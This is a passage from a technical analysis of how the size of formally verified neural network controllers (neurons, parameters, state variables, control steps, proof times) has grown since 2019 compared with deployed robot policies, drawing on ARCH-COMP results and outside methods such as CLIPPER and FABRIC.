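The next table gives the largest values verified each year under the five conditions set out earlier. Values in the same row can come from different systems.

| Year | Neurons | Parameters | State variables | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500 | 61,601 | 6 | 50 |
| 2020 | 60 | 961 | 4 | 10 |
| 2021 | 500 | 20,801 | 6 | 50 |
| 2022 | 500 | 20,801 | 12 | 50 |
| 2023 | 500 | 20,801 | 12 | 50 |
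| 2026 | 500 | 20,801 | 12 | 50 |

The 2024 and 2025 editions raised none of these values.

In 2019, Sherlock verified two controllers with 500 neurons each. The controller for Unicycle had a single layer, and the one for Sherlock-Benchmark-7, a plant with three state variables, had a layer of 300 neurons and a layer of 200. As of 2026, no tool in the competition has verified a controller with more neurons.

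By parameters, the yearly maximum fell. The network of Benchmark-7 has three inputs and one output, so its total is

4 × 300 + 301 × 200 + 201 = 61,601.

The organisers dropped this problem in 2020 too, and Sherlock, the only tool that had verified it, did not enter that year. The largest network verified since then is TORA's, which has about a third as many parameters, though this doesn't mean that the tools got worse. Growth in parameters is zero if the 2019 proof still counts as the record, and ln(20,801 / 61,601) / 7, or about −0.16 per year, if only each year's own results count.

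Losing Benchmark-7 matters because it was the problem on which analysing the network itself took most of the computation. Sherlock used its own algorithm for the network and another program, Flow*, for the plant. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report each part's share of the time, which can be used to calculate the time spent on the network per control step.

| System (2019) | Parameters | Control steps | Total time | Share spent on network | Network time per step |
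|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3,502 | 50 | 329 s | 1.8% | 0.12 s |
| TORA | 20,801 | 20 | 19.2 s | 88.1% | 0.85 s |
| Benchmark-7 | 61,601 | 4 | 41 s | 95.7% | 9.8 s |

From Unicycle to Benchmark-7, the network time per step rises about 80-fold, while the number of parameters rises only 18-fold. Three systems with different plants and initial sets are not enough to establish a general law. Benchmark-7 was feasible to verify because its horizon was only four steps. Unicycle, whose network has the most neurons, was almost entirely a test of how well a tool handles the plant.

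Another reason the 2020 values are low is that most of that year's proofs were about altered systems. ReachNN* could not verify the original controller of the adaptive cruise control problem, in which a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes, because the set it computed became extremely large within ten steps. Its developers trained a less sensitive network to imitate the original and verified that one in 529 seconds. They did the same for TORA's largest controller. VenMAS verified cruise control, TORA and Unicycle, but on versions of the plants that advance in discrete steps, and it replaced sines and cosines with small neural networks. Such changes can change the answer. For example, OVERT's developers found that TORA's controller, which works in continuous time, was unstable when they advanced the plant in steps of one second. Without the altered systems,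 the largest system verified that year is a TORA variant with 60 neurons, which ReachNN* verified in 1,583 seconds.

One year later, JuliaReach verified the original cruise controller in half a second on an ordinary laptop processor (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*). It also verified Unicycle in 100 seconds after splitting the initial set into 24 pieces. The tools had improved a great deal, but the table shows controller size only returning to 500 neurons.

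The collision avoidance problem does not break the record, although its controller has 900 neurons in total. The controller consists of nine networks with 100 neurons each, and every second the last advice given to the pilot determines which network runs. A tool analyses only one of these small networks at a time, and the property fails for some of the starting climb rates, so the problem as a whole does not count as verified.

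In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that no network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Johnson and colleagues repeated this in 2021 and said they planned to make the networks and plants more complex. The 2022 additions included a larger network, the docking network, with 512 neurons. But in 2026 Sasaki and colleagues again reported that no network had more than a thousand neurons, and they called the results essentially unchanged from 2025.

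The flat line at 500 neurons therefore reflects the choice of problems as much as the ability of the tools. Since 2020, only the docking problem has had a controller large enough to raise the record, and only by 12 neurons. Nobody has proved the docking problem on the full initial set, but its strict speed limit is at least as likely a reason as its network. The competition's results would look the same even if a tool could verify 5,000 neurons in 2023.

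The 2019 organisers suggested training controllers of many sizes for one fixed plant and seeing where each tool fails, which would have separated the two explanations. They had four cruise controllers, with 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers, but later editions used only the one with five. TORA comes with one controller of 300 neurons and two of 60, but the small ones have a different specification and initial set, so comparing them with the large one does not isolate the effect of size.

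### State dimension and horizon

State dimension is the only measure of size that grew in the competition. In 2019 the largest verified plant was cruise control, with six state variables, three for each car. The sets published for the tool Sherlock cover only one metre of the 20-metre range of starting positions for the car in front. Its developers state that it verified the full range, and that the range can be split into smaller intervals and each one verified. If this is not accepted as a proof for the full range, the first proof with six state variables dates from 2021.

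The organisers added an airplane with twelve state variables in 2020, but it could not raise the record because its specification is false. The specification limits three angles to at most 1 radian, and the initial set already extends to that limit, so some trajectories exceed it almost immediately. The quadrotor, in 2022, was the first problem with twelve state variables that a tool might have been able to prove.

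Two newcomers, POLAR and CORA, proved it in 2022. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists POLAR's proof at 647 seconds and CORA's at 3,943 seconds. Both appeared in the same edition, so neither can clearly be called the first. POLAR tracks the state with polynomials plus an error bound, which preserves how later states depend on the starting state. CORA needed a closer approximation of the network than usual, so it enclosed the first nonlinear layer with quadratic polynomials and the other layers with straight lines.

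This was a real advance, because NNV could not verify the quadrotor in 2022 or 2023, and JuliaReach could do so only for a tiny initial set. But without the quadrotor, the largest verified plant in 2026 would still have six state variables instead of twelve. Only six of the quadrotor's twelve variables vary at the start, compared with four of the six in cruise control. The growth rate from 2019 to 2026 is therefore ln(12 / 6) / 7, or 0.10 per year, for all state variables, and ln(6 / 4) / 7, or 0.06 per year, for those that vary at the start.

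The longest verified horizon has stayed at 50 control steps. Unicycle and cruise control both required that many in 2019, and so does the quadrotor. Only a proof of the current cart-pole, which requires 500 steps, would have raised the maximum.

### Proof times

The tools have become much faster on problems they could already solve. The table gives the fastest proof in each year, in seconds.

| Problem | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
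|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 329 | 100 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| TORA, largest controller | 19.2 | 2,040 | 11.4 | 22.0 | 2.9 |
| Attitude control | – | – | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Quadrotor | – | – | 647 | 358 | 33 |

Unicycle is the only problem that kept the same specification and was proved in both 2019 and 2026. Its fastest time fell 46-fold, from 329 seconds with Sherlock to 7.1 with JuliaReach, while CORA took 8.0. Speed therefore grew at a rate of ln(329 / 7.1) / 7, or 0.55 per year, doubling about every 15 months.

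The improvement behind that average had happened by 2022, when CORA verified Unicycle in 3.9 seconds and POLAR did so in 4.8. The rate was about 1.5 per year from 2019 to 2022, and the best time has got worse since, probably because of a change in hardware. Until 2022, developers ran their tools on their own machines, which ranged from an old laptop processor with 8 GB of memory to a 40-core server. In 2023 the organisers ran everything on one server, and CORA's time on Unicycle tripled. Its random simulations took five times as long, which suggests that the server was slower for this kind of work or that CORA ran more simulations. In either case, the apparent slowdown is weak evidence about the proof method.

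Times from 2023 on are more comparable, if the server has stayed similar. Over those three years, the fastest proof sped up by 0.19 per year for Unicycle, 0.7 for TORA and 0.8 for the quadrotor. The fastest proof for attitude control slowed from 1.0 to 3.2 seconds, but when times are this short, starting the program can take as long as the proof. The quadrotor had the most room for improvement and provides the clearest evidence of better algorithms. CORA's time on the quadrotor fell from 3,943 seconds to 358 in 2023, the same year its time on Unicycle rose. Its developers had added a method that tightens the approximation of selected neurons instead of treating them all alike. By 2026 CORA needed 33 seconds for the quadrotor.

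Following one tool removes the effect of changing entrants. JuliaReach took 100 seconds on Unicycle in 2021, 93 in 2022, 61 in 2023 and 7.1 in 2026. On TORA's largest controller, it took 34 minutes in 2021 and 2022, 25 minutes in 2023 and 66 seconds in 2026. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues single out this TORA problem as one on which JuliaReach became up to ten times faster between 2023 and 2024.

NNV entered every edition from 2019 to 2024. It returned "unknown" for the same TORA controller in 2020 and 2021 and failed again in 2022. In 2023 it succeeded in 22 seconds, faster than CORA, after its developers found a way to reduce the overestimate of the plant's reachable sets. NNV still could not verify Unicycle that year, although Sherlock had done so in 2019. A list of records shows only the best tool on each problem, and an engineer who picks one tool may be several years behind the best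 result.

The largest speed-up was on the TORA variant with 60 neurons. ReachNN* took 1,583 seconds to verify it in 2020, and POLAR, which shares several developers with ReachNN*, took 0.14 seconds in 2022, about 11,000 times faster. The 2020 organisers did not publish the starting ranges for this variant, so the two tools may have solved slightly different problems.

### Provable initial sets

JuliaReach's developers have reported proofs on reduced initial sets for docking and the quadrotor since 2022. These do not count as verified results, but they can show progress on unsolved problems.

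For docking, the spacecraft can start anywhere in a range 36 metres wide in each of two directions, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second in each. In 2022, JuliaReach could prove the property for positions between 87 and 89 metres and velocities between −0.01 and 0.01. In 2026 it covered the full range of positions and half the range of velocities. In units that multiply metres and metres per second, the volumes are:

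- 2² × 0.02² = 0.0016 in 2022
- 36² × 0.28² ≈ 101.6 in 2026
- 36² × 0.56² ≈ 406.4 for the full set

The provable volume grew about 63,500-fold in four years, or by 2.76 per year on the logarithmic scale. This volume has four dimensions, and the average range in each became 16 times as wide. That is 0.69 per year, which is closer to the improvement in proof times. Growth must stop soon because the full set is only four times larger than the part JuliaReach can prove. The unproven part is the hardest, since it contains the trajectories that start just below the speed limit.

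JuliaReach's provable set for the quadrotor was the same ±0.004 in 2022, 2023 and 2026. The tool improved greatly on a plant with linear equations but not on this strongly nonlinear one, although CORA could prove the full quadrotor throughout this period.

The developers chose these sets by hand and, judging by the round numbers, probably did not search for the exact limit. The 2022 docking proof took one second, so a somewhat larger set might well have worked. The 63,500-fold increase may therefore overstate the progress, and the quadrotor set may be unchanged only because nobody tried a larger one.

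In 2022, POLAR's developers tried a different approach to docking, computing reachable sets for four small boxes from corners of the initial set. Each box was 4 metres wide in position and 0.04 metres per second wide in velocity, and took about 57 seconds to compute. They found no violation but did not prove the whole property. Covering the full set would require 9² × 14² = 15,876 boxes of this size and more than ten days of computing, even if every box could be proved.

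### Success rates

The organisers also publish an overall success rate, which rose from 60% in 2021 to 75% in 2022 and 78.3% in 2023. The rate counts both verified and falsified problems as successes, so its rise doesn't necessarily show steady progress.

The 2023 figure matches 47 successes out of 60, with three tools and 20 cases each. The tools found a violation in 24 of the 47 and proved that a property holds in only 23, or 38% of the 60. Collision avoidance accounts for eight of the 20 cases because the organisers counted each combination of four starting climb rates and two rules for the pilot's response as a separate case. CORA solved each of these eight in less than half a second.

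The success rate also depends on which tools enter. POLAR solved every problem it attempted in 2022 except docking, but did not compete in 2023. A weak new tool would lower the rate even if every other tool had improved. For these reasons, the success rate is a poor measure of how fast verification is catching up.

### Yearly growth rates

The table collects the growth rates. A positive rate for time means that proofs became faster.

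| Measure | Period | First value | Last value | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2019–2026 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Parameters, each year's maximum | 2019–2026 | 61,601 | 20,801 | −0.16 |
| Parameters, record | 2019–2026 | 61,601 | 61,601 | 0 |
| State variables | 2019–2026 | 6 | 12 | 0.10 |
| State variables that vary at the start | 2019–2026 | 4 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Control steps | 2019–2026 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
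| Time for Unicycle | 2019–2026 | 329 s | 7.1 s | 0.55 |
| Time for the quadrotor | 2022–2026 | 647 s | 33 s | 0.74 |
| Docking, volume JuliaReach can prove | 2022–2026 | 0.0016 | 101.6 | 2.76 |
| Quadrotor, range JuliaReach can prove | 2022–2026 | ±0.004 | ±0.004 | 0 |

Speed has grown much faster than size, partly because a stable list of problems rewards developers for solving the same systems faster. Times from immrax do not belong in the comparison because it uses continuous feedback.

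Greater speed also allows only a small increase in size when a proof depends on splitting. The fastest quadrotor proof became 20 times faster between 2022 and 2026. A tool could use this gain to check 20 times as many pieces, but with the increase spread over the six ranges that vary at the start, each range could be divided into only 20^(1/6), or about 1.6, times as many parts. For Unicycle, which has four ranges, the 46-fold gain would allow 2.6 times as many parts per range.

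Speed and provable volume have no equivalent measure for deployed policies, so the closing rate cannot include them. The competition's rates for neurons, parameters, state variables and control steps are between −0.16 and 0.10 per year.

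## Larger systems verified outside the competition

Researchers outside ARCH-COMP choose their own plants, networks and specifications, so their results can show progress that would not appear on a fixed list of problems. Some go far beyond the competition. One method computed reachable sets for a plant with 200 state variables, and several proofs have no time limit. Whether such results change the growth rates depends on whether they meet the same five conditions and whether the plant or the property made the proof unusually easy.

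### Interval methods for large plants

Interval methods can handle many state variables because they track only a lower and an upper bound for each one. If a variable x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₂, the tool uses the lower bound of x₂ to move the lower bound of x₁ safely. If the rate is −x₁ − x₂, it uses the upper bound of x₂ instead. This gives 2n equations for a plant with n state variables, and simulating them once bounds every trajectory from the initial set. A plant with 200 state variables needs 400 equations, whereas cutting each of its 200 axes in half would produce about 10^60 pieces.

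*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) applies the idea to a platoon of up to 50 vehicles moving in a plane. Each vehicle has two positions and two velocities, so 50 vehicles have 200 state variables. Only the lead vehicle has a neural controller, with two layers of 100 neurons and 10,802 parameters. The other 49 follow it using a conventional control law. At each integration step, the tool calls an existing network verifier to bound the neural controller's output. The computation this call requires grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, but adding followers does not increase it.

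Interval bounds suffer from a severe wrapping effect because they cannot represent a slanted set. If x₁ changes at the rate x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₁, the true set only rotates, but equally wide intervals for x₁ and x₂ grow as e^t and reach about 22,000 times their initial width after ten seconds.

Analysing the controller and plant together removes part of the overestimate, as in the earlier example with one state variable. For linear plants, *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* proves that joint analysis never gives wider bounds than separate analysis.

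The platoon experiment tests how well the computation of reachable sets scales to 200 state variables. It does not prove that the platoon meets a specification, so the platoon does not count as a verified system of that size. The number of state variables is also a weak measure of difficulty, since a 51st vehicle would raise it to 204 without making the network or its task any harder. The same method did prove a property for the competition's cruise control problem, on the full initial set and for all five seconds, but that plant has only six state variables. Strictly, the guarantee applies to exact solutions of the interval equations, whereas the experiment solved them numerically in steps of 0.01 seconds.

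### Certificates without a time limit

With a Lyapunov certificate V, the tool does not have to compute over a time horizon. It only has to show that V decreases in a single control step from every state in a region, so errors do not build up from step to step as they do when computing a reachable set. However, the tool has to check the whole region, including states the system would rarely visit.

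The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, treats the plant, controller and V as a single function made of simple operations such as additions, products, sines and neurons. It computes a linear bound on the decrease of V over a box of states. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the box in two and computes a bound for each half, usually splitting along the axis where this should tighten the bound most. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of boxes at once. If each axis is divided into ten pieces and each round checks 50,000 boxes, a plant with six state variables needs 20 rounds, but one with twelve needs 20 million.

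The shape of the region is a further difficulty, because the verifier accepts only boxes and a trajectory can leave a box while V decreases. The natural region is therefore the set of states where V is at most some level ρ. In an invented example, a plant's next state is 0.5x + 0.5x³ and V = x². V decreases only for states between −1 and 1, so a proof over the box from −2 to 2 fails. Li and colleagues have the verifier show that, for every state in the box, either V exceeds ρ or V decreases. With ρ = 0.9, this condition holds everywhere except at the target, where V is already zero and the check needs a small tolerance. A complete proof must also show that the next state stays inside the box.

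*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) searches for the largest provable ρ by bisection. It also modifies the verifier to prioritize cutting boxes at the target state. The bounds there have to be especially tight because V barely changes near the target.

The plants in this work are small. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes two problems taken from it, both about a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change. The controller is a shallow ReLU network. In one problem it receives the full state, and in the other a second network estimates the state from measurements. The organisers chose random parts of the original region as test cases and scaled them to be suitably hard within the time limit, so solving one does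 not prove stability in the whole region.

Some certificates apply to a neural network that approximates the plant. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses such an approximation, and so does the newer quadrotor problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). This makes the proof easier because every nonlinear operation is then a neuron. However, a proof about the original equations would also need a bound on the approximation error.

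Certificates have therefore allowed verification over longer time horizons, but not of larger plants. Six state variables is no more than the competition's cruise control problem had in 2019. Developers also usually train the controller together with its certificate, so these results do not show that a tool could certify a controller that someone else trained for another purpose.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

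Network verification can also guarantee safety over an unlimited horizon when a safety proof for the plant already exists. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. An existing proof, in a logic for systems that combine computation and motion, shows that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever. The tool then only has to prove that the network obeys the rule. This open-loop proof about the network, together with the proof of the envelope, guarantees closed-loop safety.

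In an invented example of such a rule, a car is 65 metres behind a slower one and closing at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes one decision per second. If it coasts for a second, 45 metres remain and it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to brake to the other car's speed, so the rule allows coasting. If it instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, 44 metres remain but it needs 48.4, so the rule forbids accelerating.

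The rule contains the square of the network's output, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second tool, Mosaic, which splits a nonlinear question into many linear ones and uses exact reasoning where the approximation is inconclusive. It can also list all the regions of states in which the network violates the rule.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. In some scenarios they proved safety for an unlimited time, and in others they found and mapped the unsafe states. They report that existing closed-loop tools could not prove safety for an unlimited time because of approximation errors. The proved scenarios meet the five conditions, but the method depends on having a proved envelope. Engineers have studied aircraft collision avoidance for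 years and have proved envelopes for it. For a new walking robot, somebody would first have to find and prove one.

A barrier certificate doesn't need such an earlier proof. It is a function whose zero level separates the initial set from the unsafe region, and no trajectory can cross that level. According to Teuber and colleagues, however, nobody had scaled the verification of learned barrier certificates in continuous time beyond simple linear control functions.

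### Controllers that steer by camera

Equations of motion do not predict the pixels of a camera image, so a proof about an image-based controller needs a replacement for the camera. For the emergency brake discussed earlier, the replacement is a generator, a network trained to produce an image from the distance to the obstacle and four extra numbers that vary the image. Each extra number is between −0.01 and 0.01 and is drawn afresh at every control step. The verifier then has to consider ranges for six numbers (distance, speed and the four extra ones) instead of a range for every pixel.

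This makes it possible to verify very large networks, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce within those narrow ranges, so it doesn't apply if the lens is dirty or an unfamiliar obstacle appears.

Even for these images, the network is still hard to verify. For the version with a convolutional controller, simulation found violations in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells of the state space, and the original three-step analysis proved 2,669 safe. Of the remaining cells, Akinwande and colleagues settled only 11 besides those where drag alone stops the car. Their image experiments took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor and left 2,752 cells unresolved.

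Another approach leaves the camera out of the proof and assumes a limit on the error of the position estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* does this for an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and has three state variables. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images, and the method treats any estimate within the error limit as possible. The proof does not cover this network, so the network can be any size, but its size cannot count as a record for verified networks. The guarantee also fails if the real error ever exceeds the assumed limit.

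### CLIPPER

Open-loop verifiers can handle far larger networks than closed-loop tools, partly because they bound many pieces of a problem in parallel on graphics processors. With CLIPPER, presented in September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues try to use the same methods for closed-loop proofs.

For each nonlinear term of the plant, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, the tool first computes lower and upper values on a grid of points. It then fits one flat surface below all the lower values and another above all the upper ones. The tool can choose any tilt for these surfaces because it always shifts them until they enclose the term. It chooses tilts that make the enclosure tighter. The two surfaces have the same form as the two lines that enclose an undecided neuron, so the plant and the network can be parts of one graph that covers all control steps. The bounds then reflect how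 a late state depends on the starting state through both.

When the bounds are too loose for a proof, CLIPPER splits either the range of a state variable or a neuron, whichever it estimates would improve the final bound most. Ordinary splitting methods divide the state range only at the start, but CLIPPER can do so at any control step, such as step 15 if that is where the set of states first becomes too wide.

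Cutting at later steps helped only slightly. With 96 pieces in both cases, it reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 for Unicycle and 1.7 for attitude control, compared with cuts at the start alone. Unicycle has four dimensions and attitude control has six, so each side of the set is about 8% shorter on average. The computation took 25% longer for Unicycle and 15% longer for attitude control.

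Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems on the competition's 2025 list and that CORA solved eight. However, four of the 12 specifications are false, and a tool counted as solving those if it computed reachable sets. Of the other eight, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved five. CLIPPER but not CORA proved the attitude control problem, which has six state variables and 192 neurons, and computed reachable sets for the airplane, which has 12 state variables. Neither tool could prove the quadrotor or docking specifications.

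CLIPPER was much faster than CORA on cruise control (0.5 seconds against 60) but slower on Unicycle (79 seconds against 13) and on both navigation controllers. Akinwande and colleagues suspect it was slower on these because it stores sets as boxes, and the vehicles rotate the set when they turn.

The gain over CLIPPER's direct predecessors is larger. OVERTVerify, published in 2022, took 16,348 seconds on Unicycle, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the same computer, although it also used the graphics processor. That is a 207-fold speedup, or 1.33 per year on the logarithmic scale. This family of methods has improved rapidly, but mostly it has caught up with CORA.

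### Why a discrete-time quadrotor is harder

Akinwande and colleagues ran all of these tests on discrete-time plants that advance by Euler steps, in which each new state equals the old state plus its rate of change times the step length. The next table compares their results with those of the 2026 competition, which used continuous time.

| Problem | CORA, continuous | CORA, discrete | CROWN-Reach, continuous | CROWN-Reach, discrete |
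|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, largest controller | 9.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.9 s | not verified |
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 13.3 s | 10.5 s | not verified |
| Navigation, standard | 412 s | 265 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 s | 7.4 s | 22 s | not verified |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | not verified | just under 1 hour | not verified |

The computers differed, so small differences in running time mean little. The lost proofs are more surprising, because a discrete-time tool can ignore everything that happens between two steps and so has less to check.

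One possible cause is how the tools were adapted. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its source code. They kept the settings its developers had chosen for continuous time, which may be poorly suited to the new plants. CORA has a discrete-time mode, so this is a weaker explanation for its failure on the quadrotor.

The Euler steps may also have made the quadrotor itself less stable. Suppose a controller sets a drone's angular acceleration to −20 times its tilt angle minus 1.5 times the angle's rate of change, and updates this value ten times per second. In the exact motion, with the acceleration held constant during each step, the oscillation shrinks by 2.5% per step and falls to 28% of its original size after 50 steps. In the Euler version, the acceleration affects the angle only one step later, and the oscillation grows by 2.5% per step, reaching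 3.4 times its original size after 50 steps. In this invented example, the same controller has a factor a below 1 in the exact version of the plant and above 1 in the Euler version.

Akinwande and colleagues sampled starting states for each problem and found none that violated the discrete-time quadrotor's specification. The specification may therefore still hold, with a smaller margin of stability than in continuous time. Three tools proved the single pendulum's specification in the 2026 competition, but sampling showed that the discrete-time version violates it.

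Akinwande and colleagues give a step of one second for TORA, whose cart must stay within ±2, but their experiments probably used a shorter one. With one-second steps, a cart starting in the middle of the initial set would move from 0.65 to 0, then to −1.33 and then to about −2.67, which is outside the limits. No controller could prevent this, because the swinging weight changes the cart's velocity by at most 0.1 per step. Yet five of the six tools returned a proof. If the step was 0.1 seconds, as in other work by the same group, the proofs cover two seconds of motion instead of 20.

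Only the continuous-time results belong in the series of verified competition problems, since the original specifications refer to continuous motion. A discrete-time proof is valid for its own plant, but it could miss a violation between two steps. Including CLIPPER's results would not change the records, since its largest proved systems have 500 neurons, six state variables and 50 control steps.

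### FABRIC and the effect of network size

FABRIC, from March 2026, shortens the forward calculation by also working backwards from the goal or the unsafe region. For Unicycle, it computes reachable sets forwards for 47 of the 50 steps and backwards for the last three.

FABRIC proves safety by computing a set that contains every state from which the system might enter the unsafe region in the remaining steps, then checking that the forward set does not intersect it. To prove that the system reaches its goal, FABRIC needs a set that contains only states certain to reach it, and the forward set must lie entirely inside. This second set cannot be an overestimate, because that could include states that miss the goal. FABRIC therefore samples states, keeps those that reach the goal, fits a box between them and proves by forward analysis that every state in the box reaches the goal.

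*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* also includes controllers of several sizes for one fixed plant, which is close to the experiment that the competition's organisers suggested in 2019. The parameter counts below are calculated from the published layer sizes.

| Plant | Neurons | Parameters | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, safety and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 150 | 5,401 | 2.0 s | 17 s |
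| | 300 | 20,801 | 2.2 s | 17 s |
| | 600 | 81,601 | 3.3 s | 26 s |
| Unicycle | 250 | 1,752 | 1,303 s | 573 s |
| | 500 | 3,502 | 1,158 s | 521 s |
| | 1,000 | 7,002 | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Attitude control | 96 | 2,435 | 6,980 s | 12,366 s |
| | 192 | 8,963 | 5,823 s | 10,808 s |
| | 384 | 34,307 | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

The backward steps reduced total runtime only for Unicycle, where they made the largest case 3.7 times faster. For TORA and attitude control, the additional work took more time than it saved.

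Network size has little effect on the forward time. For TORA, 15 times as many parameters increased it by a factor of 1.7, and for attitude control, 14 times as many increased it by 3%. The plant matters far more. The smallest attitude controller took about 2,000 times as long as the largest TORA controller, for half as many control steps. The comparison may somewhat understate the effect of size, because the developers stopped each solver call after 600 seconds and accepted a looser bound. Still, it supports the suspicion that the competition's plateau at 500 neurons reflects its choice of problems more than the ability of the tools.

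FABRIC's largest networks would set records for both neurons and parameters, but the proofs don't count because the results give computing times without listing which properties the tool proved. The controllers were trained for the study, which is acceptable for a system in its own right.

The TORA specification also hardly tests the controller. Its unsafe region is a small box around the cart's rest position. The cart starts with so much energy in its motion and its spring that no controller can bring it near this box within the two seconds covered, so the safety property holds for a network of any size. The goal, a position of at least 0.5 and a velocity of at least −0.5, cannot be reached in that time. The cart starts at a position between 0.6 and 0.7 with a velocity between −0.7 and −0.6, and the spring pulls it further in the negative direction, so it is still moving away from the goal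 when the two seconds end.

The Unicycle specification has a smaller inconsistency, in that its stated operating range limits the speed to 1 but the car starts at 1.5. This may be a misprint. The 1,000-neuron network is the more credible of the two possible records, but it remains provisional because it has no stated result.

### Growth rates with the outside results

The next table covers 2019 to 2026 and starts from the competition's 2019 values. The last column shows what the growth rate would be if the outside result counted in full.

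| Measure | Competition record | Largest outside result | Growth under the five conditions | Growth with the outside result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 500 | 1,000 (FABRIC, Unicycle) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Parameters | 61,601 | 81,601 (FABRIC, TORA) | 0 | 0.04 |
| State variables | 12 | 200 (vehicle platoon) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Control steps | 50 | unlimited (certificates and envelopes) | 0 for finite horizons | not defined |

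Only the unlimited horizons clearly satisfy the conditions. They show that the competition understates progress on this measure, but a growth rate cannot be calculated from an infinite ratio. They apply to stability or permanent safety, not to deadlines. A policy that works all day needs this kind of guarantee, so the number of control steps is a poor measure of the gap wherever a certificate exists.

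The rate of 0.10 for state variables, which is based on the competition's quadrotor, is the better estimate of progress for a single machine with strongly connected state variables. The rate of 0.50 is not plausible for robots, because a drone or a legged machine cannot be divided into 50 nearly independent parts with one small network among them.

The emergency brake is missing from the table because its 24 convolutional and attention layers can't be converted into a number of neurons or parameters. Including it would probably raise both network measures far more than FABRIC does, but that growth would reflect the choice of an easy plant, a car with two state variables and a generated camera image. Among controllers that act directly on the state, the record for neurons would have doubled only once in seven years, even if FABRIC's largest network were counted.

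## Growth of the policies that run on hardware

The largest verified controllers have hardly grown since 2019, while deployed policies have grown at rates that depend heavily on the type of machine. A network that steadies a drone must produce an action within milliseconds and can do so with a few hundred neurons, while a model that follows written instructions may have billions of parameters. This section therefore groups deployed policies into three classes: small networks in fast control loops, whole-body controllers for humanoid robots, and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements.

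### Small networks in fast control loops

The series starts with ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy in simulation to follow speed and direction commands, then ran it on the robot without further training. The network has two layers, with 256 and 128 neurons, and outputs a target position for each joint 200 times per second.

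Its parameter count follows from its inputs. They are the direction of gravity (3 numbers), the body's height (1), its velocity and rotation rate (6), the joint positions and velocities (24), two earlier joint states (48), the previous action (12) and the command (3). With these 97 inputs, the total is

98 × 256 + 257 × 128 + 129 × 12 = 59,532,

slightly less than the 61,601 parameters of the largest network verified that year.

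ANYmal is still much harder to verify than a competition problem with a network of that size. Its feet make and break contact with the ground, so its equations of motion change abruptly. Its motors are also hard to model. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with an idealised motor model and another with a detailed model tuned by hand for more than a week. On the robot, neither could take a single step without falling. The policy that walked was trained in simulation with a learned motor model, a network with three layers of 32 neurons for each of the 12 joints. A proof that used this model would have to bound 1,152 neurons for the motors, three times as many as the controller's 384.

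The choice of nonlinear function also affects verification. ANYmal's controller uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, because unbounded functions such as ReLU can produce violent actions in states that did not occur in training. Splitting a neuron's input range at zero makes the bounds on ReLU exact but only tightens the bounds on tanh.

Networks of this class have grown slowly. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), which uses deliberately tiny policies, describes conventional ones as having up to two layers of 512 neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters. With ANYmal's inputs and outputs, a network of that size would have 318,988 parameters. If this is the upper end of common practice in 2026, the growth rate since 2019 is ln(318,988 / 59,532) / 7, or 0.24 per year, for parameters and 0.14 for neurons.

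The typical network may not have grown. The network that flew Swift, the drone that beat champion human pilots in a 2023 study, is usually described as having two layers of 128 neurons, fewer than ANYmal's network had in 2019. Paluch and colleagues' 2024 cart-pole network has only 1,345 parameters.

Computing power does not always limit the size of these networks. One pass through ANYmal's network took 25 microseconds on a single processor thread, so 200 passes per second used 0.5% of that thread's time. The limit was tighter for the controller that shaped the plasma in the TCV fusion reactor in 2022. By most accounts, it acted 10,000 times per second, which left 0.1 milliseconds for each decision. The 2020 controller for Google's Loon balloons had ample time to run a larger network, because the balloons changed altitude over minutes.

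### Humanoid controllers

Hwangbo and colleagues needed one set of parameters for walking on command, another for running fast and a third for getting up after a fall. They reported that a network trained in one session did not generalise across tasks. Much of the later growth comes from attempts to put many movements into one network.

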